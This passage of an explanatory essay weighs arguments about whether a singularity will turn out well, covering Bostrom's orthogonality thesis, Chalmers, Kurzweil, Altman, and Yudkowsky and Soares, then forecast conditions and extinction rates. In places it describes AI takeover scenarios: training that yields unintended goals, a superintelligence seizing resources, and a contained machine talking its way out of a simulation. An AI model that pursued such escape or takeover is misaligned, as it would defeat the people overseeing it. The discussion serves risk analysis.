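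Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes this second course in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. But a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. If the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers rose from 0.99 to 1.01, it would cross the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but the rise would barely show on Altman's curve.

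Altman also expects people to adapt because they adapted to the industrial revolution. He suggests in the same essay that AI might allow a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. If changes in work that once took 80 years came ten times as fast, people would have eight years to adjust, or eight months at a decade per month. The comparison with the industrial revolution is reassuring only if new jobs, schools and laws can speed up as much as the research does.

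Leading transhumanists no longer claim that a good outcome is guaranteed. The philosopher Max More, who made "Perpetual Progress" the first principle of his branch of the movement, said in 2002 that he considered a rapid change to posthumanity highly likely but not inevitable. He said it would take hard work and some luck, and that people might destroy the human race first. In 2009 the board of Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association) adopted a new version of the movement's declaration, which includes the sentence "Although all progress is change, not all change is progress." Hughes and Bostrom both voted for it.

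### The argument from intelligence

Another hope is that a superintelligence will be good because it is intelligent. Chalmers traced the disagreement about this to Immanuel Kant and David Hume. For Kant, reason places limits on what one can want, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. For Hume, reason only helps people get what they already want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values at all. The hopeful argument needs Kant's view and one further assumption:

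1. A fully rational being is moral.
2. Machines become more rational as they become more intelligent.
3. An intelligence explosion will therefore be a "morality explosion" too, in Chalmers's phrase.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Bostrom's objection in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) does not require Hume to be right. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant mind and a dull one could have the same final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

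The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a system can use for any goal. He illustrated this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit called such a preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning his life around it.

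Suppose that Hume was wrong and that some moral beliefs do move anyone who holds them. Bostrom gave three ways in which his thesis could still be true:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs.
- Its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires.

He allowed some exceptions, though they don't imply that a powerful machine will be moral. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

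Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will probably build. It therefore refutes the claim that a good outcome is certain, but it does not show that a bad one is likely. Someone who thinks intelligence and kindness usually go together could accept the thesis and still be optimistic.

That optimist still has to explain how a machine's values would improve. On one popular view, described in an essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015), rational agents are unwilling to change their desires because a changed future self would no longer pursue their present goals. Bostrom makes the same point about machines. He allows that an agent might change its final goals on purpose, for example by adopting a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or because it already wants to become compassionate. The first improvement depends on others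 having something to offer, and the second requires the agent to have had a good goal from the start.

Good suggested another way intelligence might lead to kindness. His "Meta-Golden Rule", as Vinge paraphrased it, is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. A superintelligence might follow it in case it met something stronger. Vinge found the idea wonderful but admitted that most of his friends did not believe it and that the benefit of following the rule was hard to explain. For the machine to benefit, the stronger being would have to find out how the machine had treated people and care about it.

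Even a moral machine might not be good for humans. Chalmers distinguished what is good for us from what is good from a neutral standpoint. If the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, a perfectly moral superintelligence might conclude that better minds should replace ours. A Kantian could reply that morality forbids treating people merely as obstacles, but that reply offers a guarantee only if the Kantian theory of morality is correct.

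### The argument from merging

Kurzweil's answer to the danger is that there will be no separate race of machines to fear:

1. People will merge with their technology.
2. The merged beings will keep human values.
3. The most powerful minds will therefore want what people want.

Chalmers thought that systems based on human brains would probably share our basic values, including our faults, which we at least understand well. This would avoid the problem of giving a machine values from scratch. He saw extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration as the four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence, and he preferred integration.

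The main difficulty is timing, because Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, direct links between brains and computers during the 2030s, and a full merger only around 2045. If AI became superintelligent before most people had merged with it, a machine with the wrong goals could have years to act. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) reported that most believers in a singularity doubt that enhancement can keep people in control, because organic brains are much harder to modify than computers.

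If joining is voluntary, the merger could protect only those who join, even if, as a defender can reply, it is gradual and has already begun. Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly", but he also expects that many people will go on living much as before and that at least some will probably "plug in". The roboticist Hans Moravec was blunter about those who do not. Hughes quotes him as saying that an entity that cannot keep up with its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and that this may be a routine fate for humans who stay too long on Earth.

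The second premise is also doubtful. If a person's intelligence grew a million-fold, as Kurzweil expects by 2045, the biological brain would contribute about a millionth of it. Chalmers thought that people who wanted to match the machines' speed would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Their values might survive the change, as they survive the replacement of most of the body's atoms, but nobody has tested this. Bostrom warned that copying a brain into a computer, or enhancing the copy, could easily corrupt its goals. Even a perfect copy of human values would include ambition and cruelty.

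Kurzweil gave the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics a long chapter in his 2005 book, so Hughes was a little harsh to write that Kurzweil gives little weight to predictions of disaster. In the book, Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical safeguard would work against a greater intelligence, because it would get round measures devised by a lesser one. His remedy was to make it more likely that future machines reflect values such as liberty and tolerance. This is a sensible aim, but his concession means that he could not promise success.

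### The argument for near-certain doom

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected more intelligent beings to be better at finding out what is good. He later abandoned that view and became the best-known advocate of the opposite one. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They apply the title to any superintelligence that someone builds with methods and knowledge similar to today's. Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

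1. Developers do not write the goals of a modern AI system. They train it until it behaves well, and they cannot read off which goals it has acquired.
2. Goals that produce good behaviour in training will almost certainly lead to something else once the system is far more capable.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would use the matter and energy that people need to live, and would win any conflict over them.
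4. Developers could not learn from this failure, because it would kill them.

For the second step, they compare training with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners that contain no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution favored would have been unlikely to predict this.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review of the book, considered the comparison weak because developers can test a system in many situations, examine it and retrain it, whereas evolution had no aim and made no such checks. He also argued that a system whose goals are slightly wrong need not want to kill everyone. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, focused on the jump from harmless to unstoppable machines. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can learn from smaller failures, and the fourth step no longer follows.

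Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Collier that a machine unable to take over the world differs from one that can in exactly the respect that matters, so the first real test of any safety method would still come when failure is fatal. This is a good reason to distrust reassuring test results, but it does not show that the methods will fail.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how confident anyone can be. To be 95 per cent certain of the conclusion by this route, a reader must be almost 99 per cent certain of each of the four steps, given the ones before it. Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of calculation because a critic can make any forecast look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and because there may be many other routes to the same result. The objection is fair, but someone who relies on other routes needs evidence for those too. The orthogonality thesis shows that such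 a machine is possible, and the tendency of very different agents to acquire resources shows why it would be dangerous, but neither makes the conclusion almost certain.

### What Altman asserts and what he hedges

Altman and the two authors of the book are further apart in tone than in logic, because both forecasts depend on a condition.

| | Altman | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | "The takeoff has started" | Nobody has built a superintelligence yet |
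| Outcome | The future can be vastly better than the present | Everyone dies |
| Condition | People solve the safety problems and share access widely | Someone builds it with roughly today's methods |
| Left open | How far beyond human intelligence machines can go | When it happens and how the machine wins |

Altman makes bolder claims about progress than about human welfare. He writes that the least likely part of the work is over and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but that people can only "theoretically" have anything else with abundant intelligence, energy and good governance. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to go "really wrong", and notes that a small fault in a system used by hundreds of millions of people can do great harm.

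Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up Altman's thesis as "AI is all upside". That fits the essay's mood but leaves out these warnings. Fiona Jackson, in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, found it unclear whether he thinks developers must deal with the dangers before going on. He does say that developers should first solve the alignment problem, meaning they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he says only that this "might" be the best path, and he thinks the takeoff began before anyone completed the first step.

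In Altman's view, then, engineers still have to produce any guarantee of a good outcome. He was less guarded in a July 2026 interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive". He does not mention the need for alignment in the quoted remarks. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with his essay that alignment must come first, but unlike him, they think nobody currently knows how to achieve it.

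### A secular millennium?

Certainty about paradise or doom has a long religious history, and critics have accused believers in a singularity of continuing it. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), Hughes compared modern hopes and fears about technology with older expectations of a millennium, a perfect age after the present world ends. He identified four biases that such expectations encourage: being certain of utopia, being certain of catastrophe, believing that human effort makes no difference, and believing that a few special people or actions can save everyone.

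Hughes found excessive optimism and fatalism in Kurzweil's followers, and pessimism and fatalism in the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who expected AI to cause "mega-deaths". He also found that some supporters of the Singularity Institute believed a small group could save the world by writing a friendly AI.

In his 2012 paper he quoted a reply that someone, presumably a believer in the singularity, had added to a Wikipedia article. This person accepted some similarities to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven, but listed important differences: people would cause the singularity, its nature would depend on what they did, its outcome was uncertain, nobody would punish unbelievers, and the belief rested on evidence. A 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members gives this reply some support, since more than nine out of ten expected progress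 to come from human accomplishment, not from divine intervention or grace.

The reply works for Vinge, More and Wood, who treat the outcome as open. It doesn't work for people who think a good singularity is certain, because two of the differences on the list don't apply to them. Some believers welcome the comparison. The Mormon Transhumanist Association sees parallels between the singularity and the Mormon Millennium, and Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a joke picture of him as a street prophet.

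Resembling a religious prophecy doesn't make a forecast false. Astronomers and prophets have both predicted eclipses, and the astronomers were right because of their methods. The comparison is most useful as a reminder to check whether people believe a forecast because of the evidence or because it fits a familiar story. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* places today's AI pessimists beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world. The list shows that people often make such predictions on poor grounds, but it could not include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

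The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, welcomed Hughes's middle position but objected that he had not explained why fatalism is so common among transhumanists. His later paper partly answers this by linking belief in unstoppable technology to libertarian politics, since a singularity that arrives by itself requires no collective action by governments, which libertarians distrust. This might explain why some people like the idea, but it has no bearing on whether the trend will continue.

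### Fuller's objection and Wood's alternative

In a 2015 essay for the IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller prefers a "proactionary" attitude, which means looking for what a disruption might make possible. His model is Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation analyst who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller argues that people should imagine some disasters have already happened and redesign the world so they can carry on. He credits this way of thinking with producing the internet, which came partly from the American military's wish to keep scientists in contact during an attack.

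Fuller's examples are all disasters that never came or that left survivors. He thinks losing a large part of humanity is much more likely than total extinction, and his advice is often sound for disasters of that kind. But Bostrom was concerned with losses from which nobody recovers, and a network built to survive an attack is useful only if someone is left to use it.

Fuller also asks why Bostrom's scenario contains no cyborgs, since humans and machines may blend until it makes no sense to ask which side wins. He expects people to come to want the world they think most likely, which psychologists call adaptive preference formation. A later generation might then judge a transition a success. He admits that those who did not survive it, or who had formed their values earlier, might disagree.

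This would make a good outcome very easy to guarantee, because survivors whose preferences had changed enough would approve of whatever happened. Chalmers warned that a machine could similarly satisfy human values by changing them. A guarantee worth having must therefore refer to values that people can endorse before the change.

Wood takes the danger as a reason to act. He insists on a "stark duality of possible outcomes" and borrows the terms "positive singularity" and "negative singularity" from the science fiction writer David Brin. In Brin's positive version, ordinary people can take part in dramatic self-improvement, but no one is forced to. Wood thinks people urgently need to learn to manage the technologies that could lead to superintelligence, and that it will probably be too late once superintelligence exists.

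Wood supports this with an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell about "singular points", where a tiny influence has an enormous effect. For example, a rock balanced on a mountainside can roll into either of two valleys. Maxwell concluded that prediction is impossible at such a point. This is a problem for Wood, because someone who cannot predict the effect of a push doesn't know which way to push. One answer is to act earlier, while the rock is still some way from the edge and a push has a fairly predictable effect. Wood in effect recommends this, and it means that people may achieve a good outcome by working for it.

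### What a guarantee would require

To be certain of a good outcome, people would have to meet five conditions before the first superintelligence began to act:

1. **They would have to state what they want.** Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued from moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommended theories based on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Someone must then decide what counts as thinking more clearly.
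2. **Engineers would have to give the machine those values.** Bostrom noted that this might be hard even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. A near miss might not be enough. Chalmers pointed out that a machine that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence could not be expected to keep humans alive in the long run.
3. **Every later machine would have to keep the values.** If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing them on intact, the chance of their surviving 20 generations would be about 82 per cent, and 100 generations about 37 per cent. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which a machine had to create a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right.
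4. **Every builder would have to succeed.** If ten groups each had an independent 95 per cent chance of building a safe machine, the chance that all ten did so would be about 60 per cent. A safe machine that came first might stop the others, but then people would depend entirely on that one machine.
5. **People would have to check all this in advance.** Chalmers proposed studying early systems in a simulated world, but a perfectly sealed simulation would be useless, because merely observing it lets information out. A superintelligence that could communicate with its observers could probably talk its way out, as Vinge's prisoner did.

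Past progress meets none of these conditions, because earlier tools had no goals of their own to specify. The argument from intelligence would make the first two unnecessary, because the machine would find good values for itself, but according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee this. Merging addresses the first two conditions by starting with human values, but it doesn't address the other three and may come too late.

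Yudkowsky's earlier proposal came closest to a guarantee. He wanted a "provably friendly" AI, whose designers could prove that it and all its successors would keep certain benign values. Chalmers thought this ideal worth aiming for but considered it optimistic to expect the first superintelligence to come about this way. Even a valid proof would cover only the values the designers had written down. Chalmers suggested giving the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He called this "very far from foolproof" and claimed only that it might improve the odds.

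## How forecasts set disasters and other outside events aside

Chalmers suggested that engineers give the first superhuman machines a strong aversion to creating successors. This might make a singularity safer, but it would also delay it for as long as the aversion lasted. The aversion would be what he calls a defeater, and each step of his argument applies only if there are no defeaters.

Most forecasters attach a similar condition. "If no great disaster occurs, a singularity will probably follow" is a weaker claim than "a singularity will probably happen", so a reader who overlooks the condition will think the forecast is stronger than it is. AI researchers who answered the surveys were also told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so their forecasts are weaker in the same way.

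### How the conditions differ

In the FAQ, Bostrom reported that Vinge considers a singularity likely "provided that we manage to avoid destroying civilization". That condition sets aside a nuclear war severe enough to end civilization, but not a law against AI research or a general loss of interest in it, since civilization would survive both.

In his talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters" and referred his audience to a book by Martin Rees for the disasters. This claim can be true even if a singularity is improbable. For example, if the chances were 50 per cent for a disaster, 20 per cent for a singularity, 15 per cent for a long stagnation and 15 per cent for a world of total surveillance, the singularity would be the most likely non-disaster.

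Von Foerster and colleagues derived the doomsday equation by starting from ordinary exponential growth. They wrote that a population grows this way only in conditions "close to being paradise", with no environmental hazards, unlimited food and no harmful interaction between individuals. In other conditions, hazards, predators and competition for food can change births or deaths. Researchers can say nothing about the population's long-term development unless they understand how these factors affect it.

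The doomsday equation, by contrast, includes hazards but assumes that larger populations cope better with nature, so hazards lose force as the population grows. The curve was also fitted to population estimates from two thousand years that included the Black Death and two world wars, so it already reflected the average effect of such events. Lowering the forecast to allow for another plague of the same size would count plagues twice. The same applies to trends in computing that continued through wars and depressions.

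Forecasts without any condition are rare. Chalmers describes one in his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable:

1. A universe that expanded forever would allow black holes to evaporate, which would violate quantum mechanics, so the universe must eventually collapse.
2. The collapse can obey the other laws of physics only if some intelligence steers it.
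3. No carbon-based life could survive so close to the end, so the intelligence must be artificial.

Chalmers expected most physicists to question the claims about black holes and collapse. He also pointed out that an AI of human intelligence or below might be able to steer the collapse, in which case physics would not require a singularity. Even if Tipler were right, his argument would give no useful date, because the intelligence could appear as late as the last stages of the universe.

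### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers named three kinds of defeater, any of which could keep people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems:

- A disaster, such as a world war or an accident with self-copying nanomachines, could stop technological progress.
- Disinclination means that those who could create more intelligent systems don't want to.
- Active prevention means that someone stops them by legal, financial or military means.

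By Chalmers's definition, someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. If they don't do it, they must lack the motivation or the favourable circumstances. He therefore called disinclination and active prevention motivational defeaters, and disasters situational defeaters. He later added shortages of resources to the situational group.

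A defeater could arise before anyone builds human-level AI, between human-level and superhuman AI, or between superhuman AI and superintelligence. If each stage had an independent 10 per cent chance of a defeater, the chance of getting through all three would be about 73 per cent. At the later stages, a machine could be the one reluctant to create a more intelligent successor, and it might also be able to stop others from creating one.

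A believer in the singularity could reply that if just one superhuman machine greatly valued creating still better machines, the reluctance of all the others would not matter. Chalmers thought this was probably correct if that machine came first. If it came later, the existing machines might keep it under control.

### Five hard cases

Some events are easy to classify and others are difficult. The last column of the table shows whether progress in AI makes each event more likely.

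| Event | Type of defeater | Likely effect | Does AI progress make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Situational | Delay, or prevention if nobody recovers | No |
| Nuclear war | Situational | Long delay, possibly prevention | Possibly, if states fight over AI |
| Legal ban | Motivational | Delay for as long as states enforce it | Yes |
| Earthquake at a chip plant | Situational | Short delay | No, but progress can make the damage worse |
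| Shortage of energy or materials | Situational, or no defeater at all | Depends on whether it ends | Yes, because AI uses both |

Although nuclear war is deliberate, it belongs in the same category as an asteroid strike, because the survivors might still want to build AI but lack the means. A ban is harder to classify, because it is an unfavourable circumstance for an engineer who wants to build AI but would be imprisoned for it. Chalmers counted a ban as motivational because it lasts only while other people want to prevent the work, and he doubted that they could keep preventing it indefinitely.

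How much an earthquake would delay AI research depends on how chip production is spread across factories. Losing one plant would hardly matter if a hundred made similar chips, but it could delay research by a year or more if that plant made most of the world's best chips.

Vinge worried about a much larger failure of the same kind. He expected software to survive most attacks as long as people used many different programs, but he saw semiconductors as a "single failure point" because certain parts are so uniform and are built into almost everything. An electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics, would have done little harm to a society without electronics. He thought most people overlooked this danger because they happily ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify when the behaviour that causes it keeps bringing greater rewards. He recommended encouraging hobbyists who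 build things without semiconductors, because he thought this "might save civilization" after such a failure.

A shortage of resources is the most difficult case, as Chalmers acknowledged. If people know how to build a superhuman machine but a power shortage stops them for ten years, the shortage is a defeater and his argument is unaffected. If the machine would need more energy than anyone could ever supply, people never had the capacity to build it, and one of his premises is false. He admitted that the line between these cases is blurry but thought this would not matter much for his purposes. It does matter to anyone testing the argument, because where the line is drawn determines whether a shortage counts as a defeater or refutes the forecast.

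Chalmers observed that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something such as energy. But he expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of superhuman machines, and thought the machines would probably find new supplies. Von Foerster and colleagues were even more confident about food. Technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, so they expected it to do so for at least three more. They wrote that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Population growth slowed within one generation because people chose to have smaller families, not because food ran out.

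### Does the condition make the claim empty?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and criticized it on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009). In the version republished by the IEET, he recalls that someone asked what a defeater was, and that Chalmers more or less answered that it was anything humans or nature could do to hinder the development of AI. Pigliucci objected that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". He also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that he left others to disprove his premises instead of giving reasons for them.

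If Pigliucci reported the talk accurately, his complaint was fair. The paper Chalmers published the next year answers most of it. In it, he defines the three levels of AI, argues for each of the three premises separately and divides the defeaters into kinds. He also stresses that not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion "near-trivial".

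The claim therefore has content, since several discoveries could refute it even in a world of perfect peace and limitless enthusiasm. Chalmers lists some of them as obstacles that are not defeaters:

- Human intelligence might already be close to the highest level possible.
- Higher levels might exist, but humans might be unable to create a system more intelligent than themselves.
- Improvements might shrink with each generation. If a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.
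- The ability that improves might be too narrow. Machines could become ever better at programming without getting better at science, politics or war.

Chalmers thought none of these likely enough to defeat his argument, though he had no conclusive case against them.

Pigliucci's objection still has some force in practice, because it can be hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of will. When the United States stopped landing people on the Moon in 1972, it was clearly able to continue, because it had already landed six crews. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so if none exists in 2300, a defender could claim that people were able to build one but never wanted to enough. To make the claim testable, a forecaster would have to state in advance what would count as strong motivation and favourable circumstances, such as a certain level of research spending during decades without a major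 war.

Hanson called Chalmers's conclusion too weak for a different reason. Average intelligence test scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture adds to what people can do, so he thought intelligence would eventually reach any level without a singularity. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit, "within centuries", which is the only thing that makes the conclusion interesting. At three points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years. That might match superhuman AI, but it would fall far short of a gap like the one between a mouse and a human.

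A long time limit also gives defeaters longer to occur. If the yearly chance of one were 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one would be about 3 per cent over 30 years and 26 per cent over 300. Chalmers allowed centuries, which makes it more plausible that people will learn to build AI in that time, but also means that the condition "absent defeaters" excludes more possible futures. This doesn't matter for short-lived defeaters, since three centuries leave plenty of time to recover from them.

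### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

A claim can have content and still be of little use if its condition will probably fail. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". According to Chalmers, Prinz's reasoning ran as follows:

1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have created many simulated worlds.
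2. There are then many more simulated people than real ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves.
3. Our creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.
4. A defeater is therefore to be expected.

Chalmers disputed the third step. Superintelligent scientists might run millions of simulations at once and look only at the final statistics, as people do when they leave a program running overnight. A simulated superintelligence that nobody observed would have little opportunity to escape, so its creators would have little reason to destroy it.

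Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy humanity before a singularity. Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" and was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity if there are no defeaters. That answer is consistent, but it confirms Prinz's main point. Nobody can say how likely a singularity is without estimating how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers had conceded in his first paper that arguments about AI alone cannot rule defeaters out.

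A forecaster can include them with the law of total probability. Let S be a singularity by some date, such as 2100, and let D be a great disaster that comes before that date and before any singularity. Then:

P(S) = P(S|no D) · P(no D) + P(S|D) · P(D)

The vertical bar means "given". To take some purely illustrative values, suppose a singularity has a 60 per cent chance if there is no disaster and a 20 per cent chance if there is one, and that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance. The calculation is then:

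P(S) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56

The disaster lowers the forecast by only four percentage points, because it is improbable and people might recover in time. If it had a 50 per cent chance of happening, the forecast would be 40 per cent. In general, the reduction equals the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much it would lower the forecast if it happened, here 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2).

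The formula is useful even if nobody can estimate how well people would recover from a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, the chance of a singularity must lie between 54 per cent, if a singularity never follows a disaster, and 64 per cent, if one always does. It would be 60 per cent if a disaster made no difference. Not knowing how well people would recover therefore widens the range by at most the chance of a disaster, which here is 10 percentage points.

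Chalmers gave one forecast without a condition, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. This implies that the chance of wars, bans, technical failure or anything else preventing it by then is below one half.

### Causes inside the forecast

The formula is always true, but it is easy to apply only when a forecaster can estimate the chance of a disaster separately from the pace of AI. A forecaster can do this for an asteroid, whose path doesn't depend on what researchers do. For other events, a forecaster can ask whether they would become less likely if AI research stopped. If so, they are at least partly a result of the process being forecast.

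Many of the disasters that worried transhumanists fail this test, or a similar test for technology in general. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that the gravest existential risks of the coming decades would be "of our own making". Progress in genetic engineering would bring better medicines and more effective biological weapons. Nanotechnology might go through a dangerous period when people could build destructive self-copying machines but not yet defend against them, and an arms race between states could make that period worse. These technologies are part of the same general progress that is supposed to lead to a singularity, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress can't assume that the risks will stay at their old level.

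A war over AI is linked to the forecast even more directly. Chalmers thought an arms race might begin once states understood what an intelligence explosion could do. A government that expected a rival to build a superintelligence next year would have a reason to attack that it would lack if the machine were a century away. Voters are also more likely to demand a ban when the machines are close and frightening.

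An example with invented figures shows how large the resulting error can be:

| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a singularity without a disaster | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a singularity after a disaster | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a singularity | 62% | 39% |

Suppose progress is fast, and a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a singularity at 80 per cent if no disaster occurs. But the forecaster takes the chance of a disaster, 5 per cent, from a historical record of slow progress. The formula then gives a 77 per cent chance of a singularity, although the true figure is 62. The estimate is wrong because it combines a figure that is right for fast progress with one that is right only for slow progress.

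D must include only disasters that happen before a singularity. If a superintelligence destroyed humanity, the disaster would confirm the forecast of a singularity. But if AI below that level caused a collapse that stopped all further research, as Chalmers thought possible, the collapse would be a defeater.

A forecast can help prevent what it predicts. Von Foerster and colleagues hoped their paper in *Science* would add fuel to the debate about whether to control population growth. They saw no need to wait for an outside force to stop that growth, because people's surroundings depended less and less on nature and more on society. In Chalmers's terms, they wanted a motivational defeater. Birth rates did fall, though probably not because of the paper.

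### Delay and prevention

Disasters, bans and changes of mind may be temporary, and how much a temporary one matters depends on the forecast. Suppose every country banned research on more capable AI for five years from the start of 2027. Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030 would almost certainly fail, and so would Kurzweil's of human-level AI in 2029. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 would still be possible, because 13 years would remain after the ban. A forecast of "within centuries" would hardly be affected.

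If only one developer stopped, the delay would be shorter. Suppose the leading company paused for six months while its closest rival was three months behind and kept working. The rival would take the lead after three months, so the first superhuman machine would arrive at most three months late.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed making a pause apply to everyone by building an "AI Nanny", a superhuman machine that would stop anyone from building another until people better understood the risks. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that it would work, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary machine. An enormous worldwide project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could still ruin it.

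The fall in birth rates is a poor model for how people might decide against a singularity. Billions of families made their own choices, without a treaty or an authority overseeing them. Population growth slowed even though many couples still had five or six children, because the growth rate depends on the average family. But the first superintelligence will arrive whenever anyone manages to build it, so a widespread loss of interest would prevent a singularity only if it included everyone able to bring one about.

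## How much natural catastrophes change the forecast

Asteroids, eruptions and earthquakes are the easiest outside events to add to a forecast, because their rate doesn't depend on how fast AI research goes. A catastrophe could prevent a singularity by killing everyone or permanently destroying civilization, or delay it while the survivors rebuild. It could also change who builds the first superintelligence, and how carefully, even if the date hardly moved.

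### The yearly risk of natural extinction

Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers have no past cases to count, and any list of natural hazards might omit an undiscovered one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by using only how long humanity has survived.

If extinction has the same chance, μ, every year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but still possible. The whole genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and using that figure instead gives a bound ten times lower.

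| Record | Chance of surviving so long at this rate | Yearly rate | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| Modern humans | One in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Genus *Homo* | One in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% |

These risks hardly change a forecast. If a forecaster gives a singularity a 60 per cent chance within a century, assuming no disaster occurs, allowing for the risk of natural extinction lowers that by at most 0.4 percentage points. For a forecast about 2045, the reduction is less than 0.15 points, and nobody knows the chance of a singularity that precisely.

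The bound covers extinction but not a permanent collapse of civilization. Industrial society is only about 250 years old, and it would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long even if the risk of collapse in any 20-year period were 17 per cent.

### Whether survivors can trust their record

Anyone who studies human survival belongs to a species that survived. If science takes a long time to develop, every scientist will find that their species has survived for a long time, even if most intelligent species go extinct early. Humanity's record of survival could therefore make extinction look rarer than it is.

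Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how large this bias could be with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In the simplest model, this ability has the same small chance of appearing every year. Even if the ability usually took billions of years to appear, the bound would loosen only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the less cautious bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

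The bias stays small because, when the extinction rate is high, only species that develop science quickly survive long enough to do so. If species typically lasted 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, the few species that developed it would have done so within about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a much shorter record than ours do.

In two further models, the chance rises over time or several steps must happen in a row. The bias is larger in these models, but it is severe only if they make an early start almost impossible. In the fourth model, the extreme case, science always takes a fixed time. If that time were 200,000 years, every species able to ask the question would have survived at least that long, so it could learn nothing about the risk from its record.

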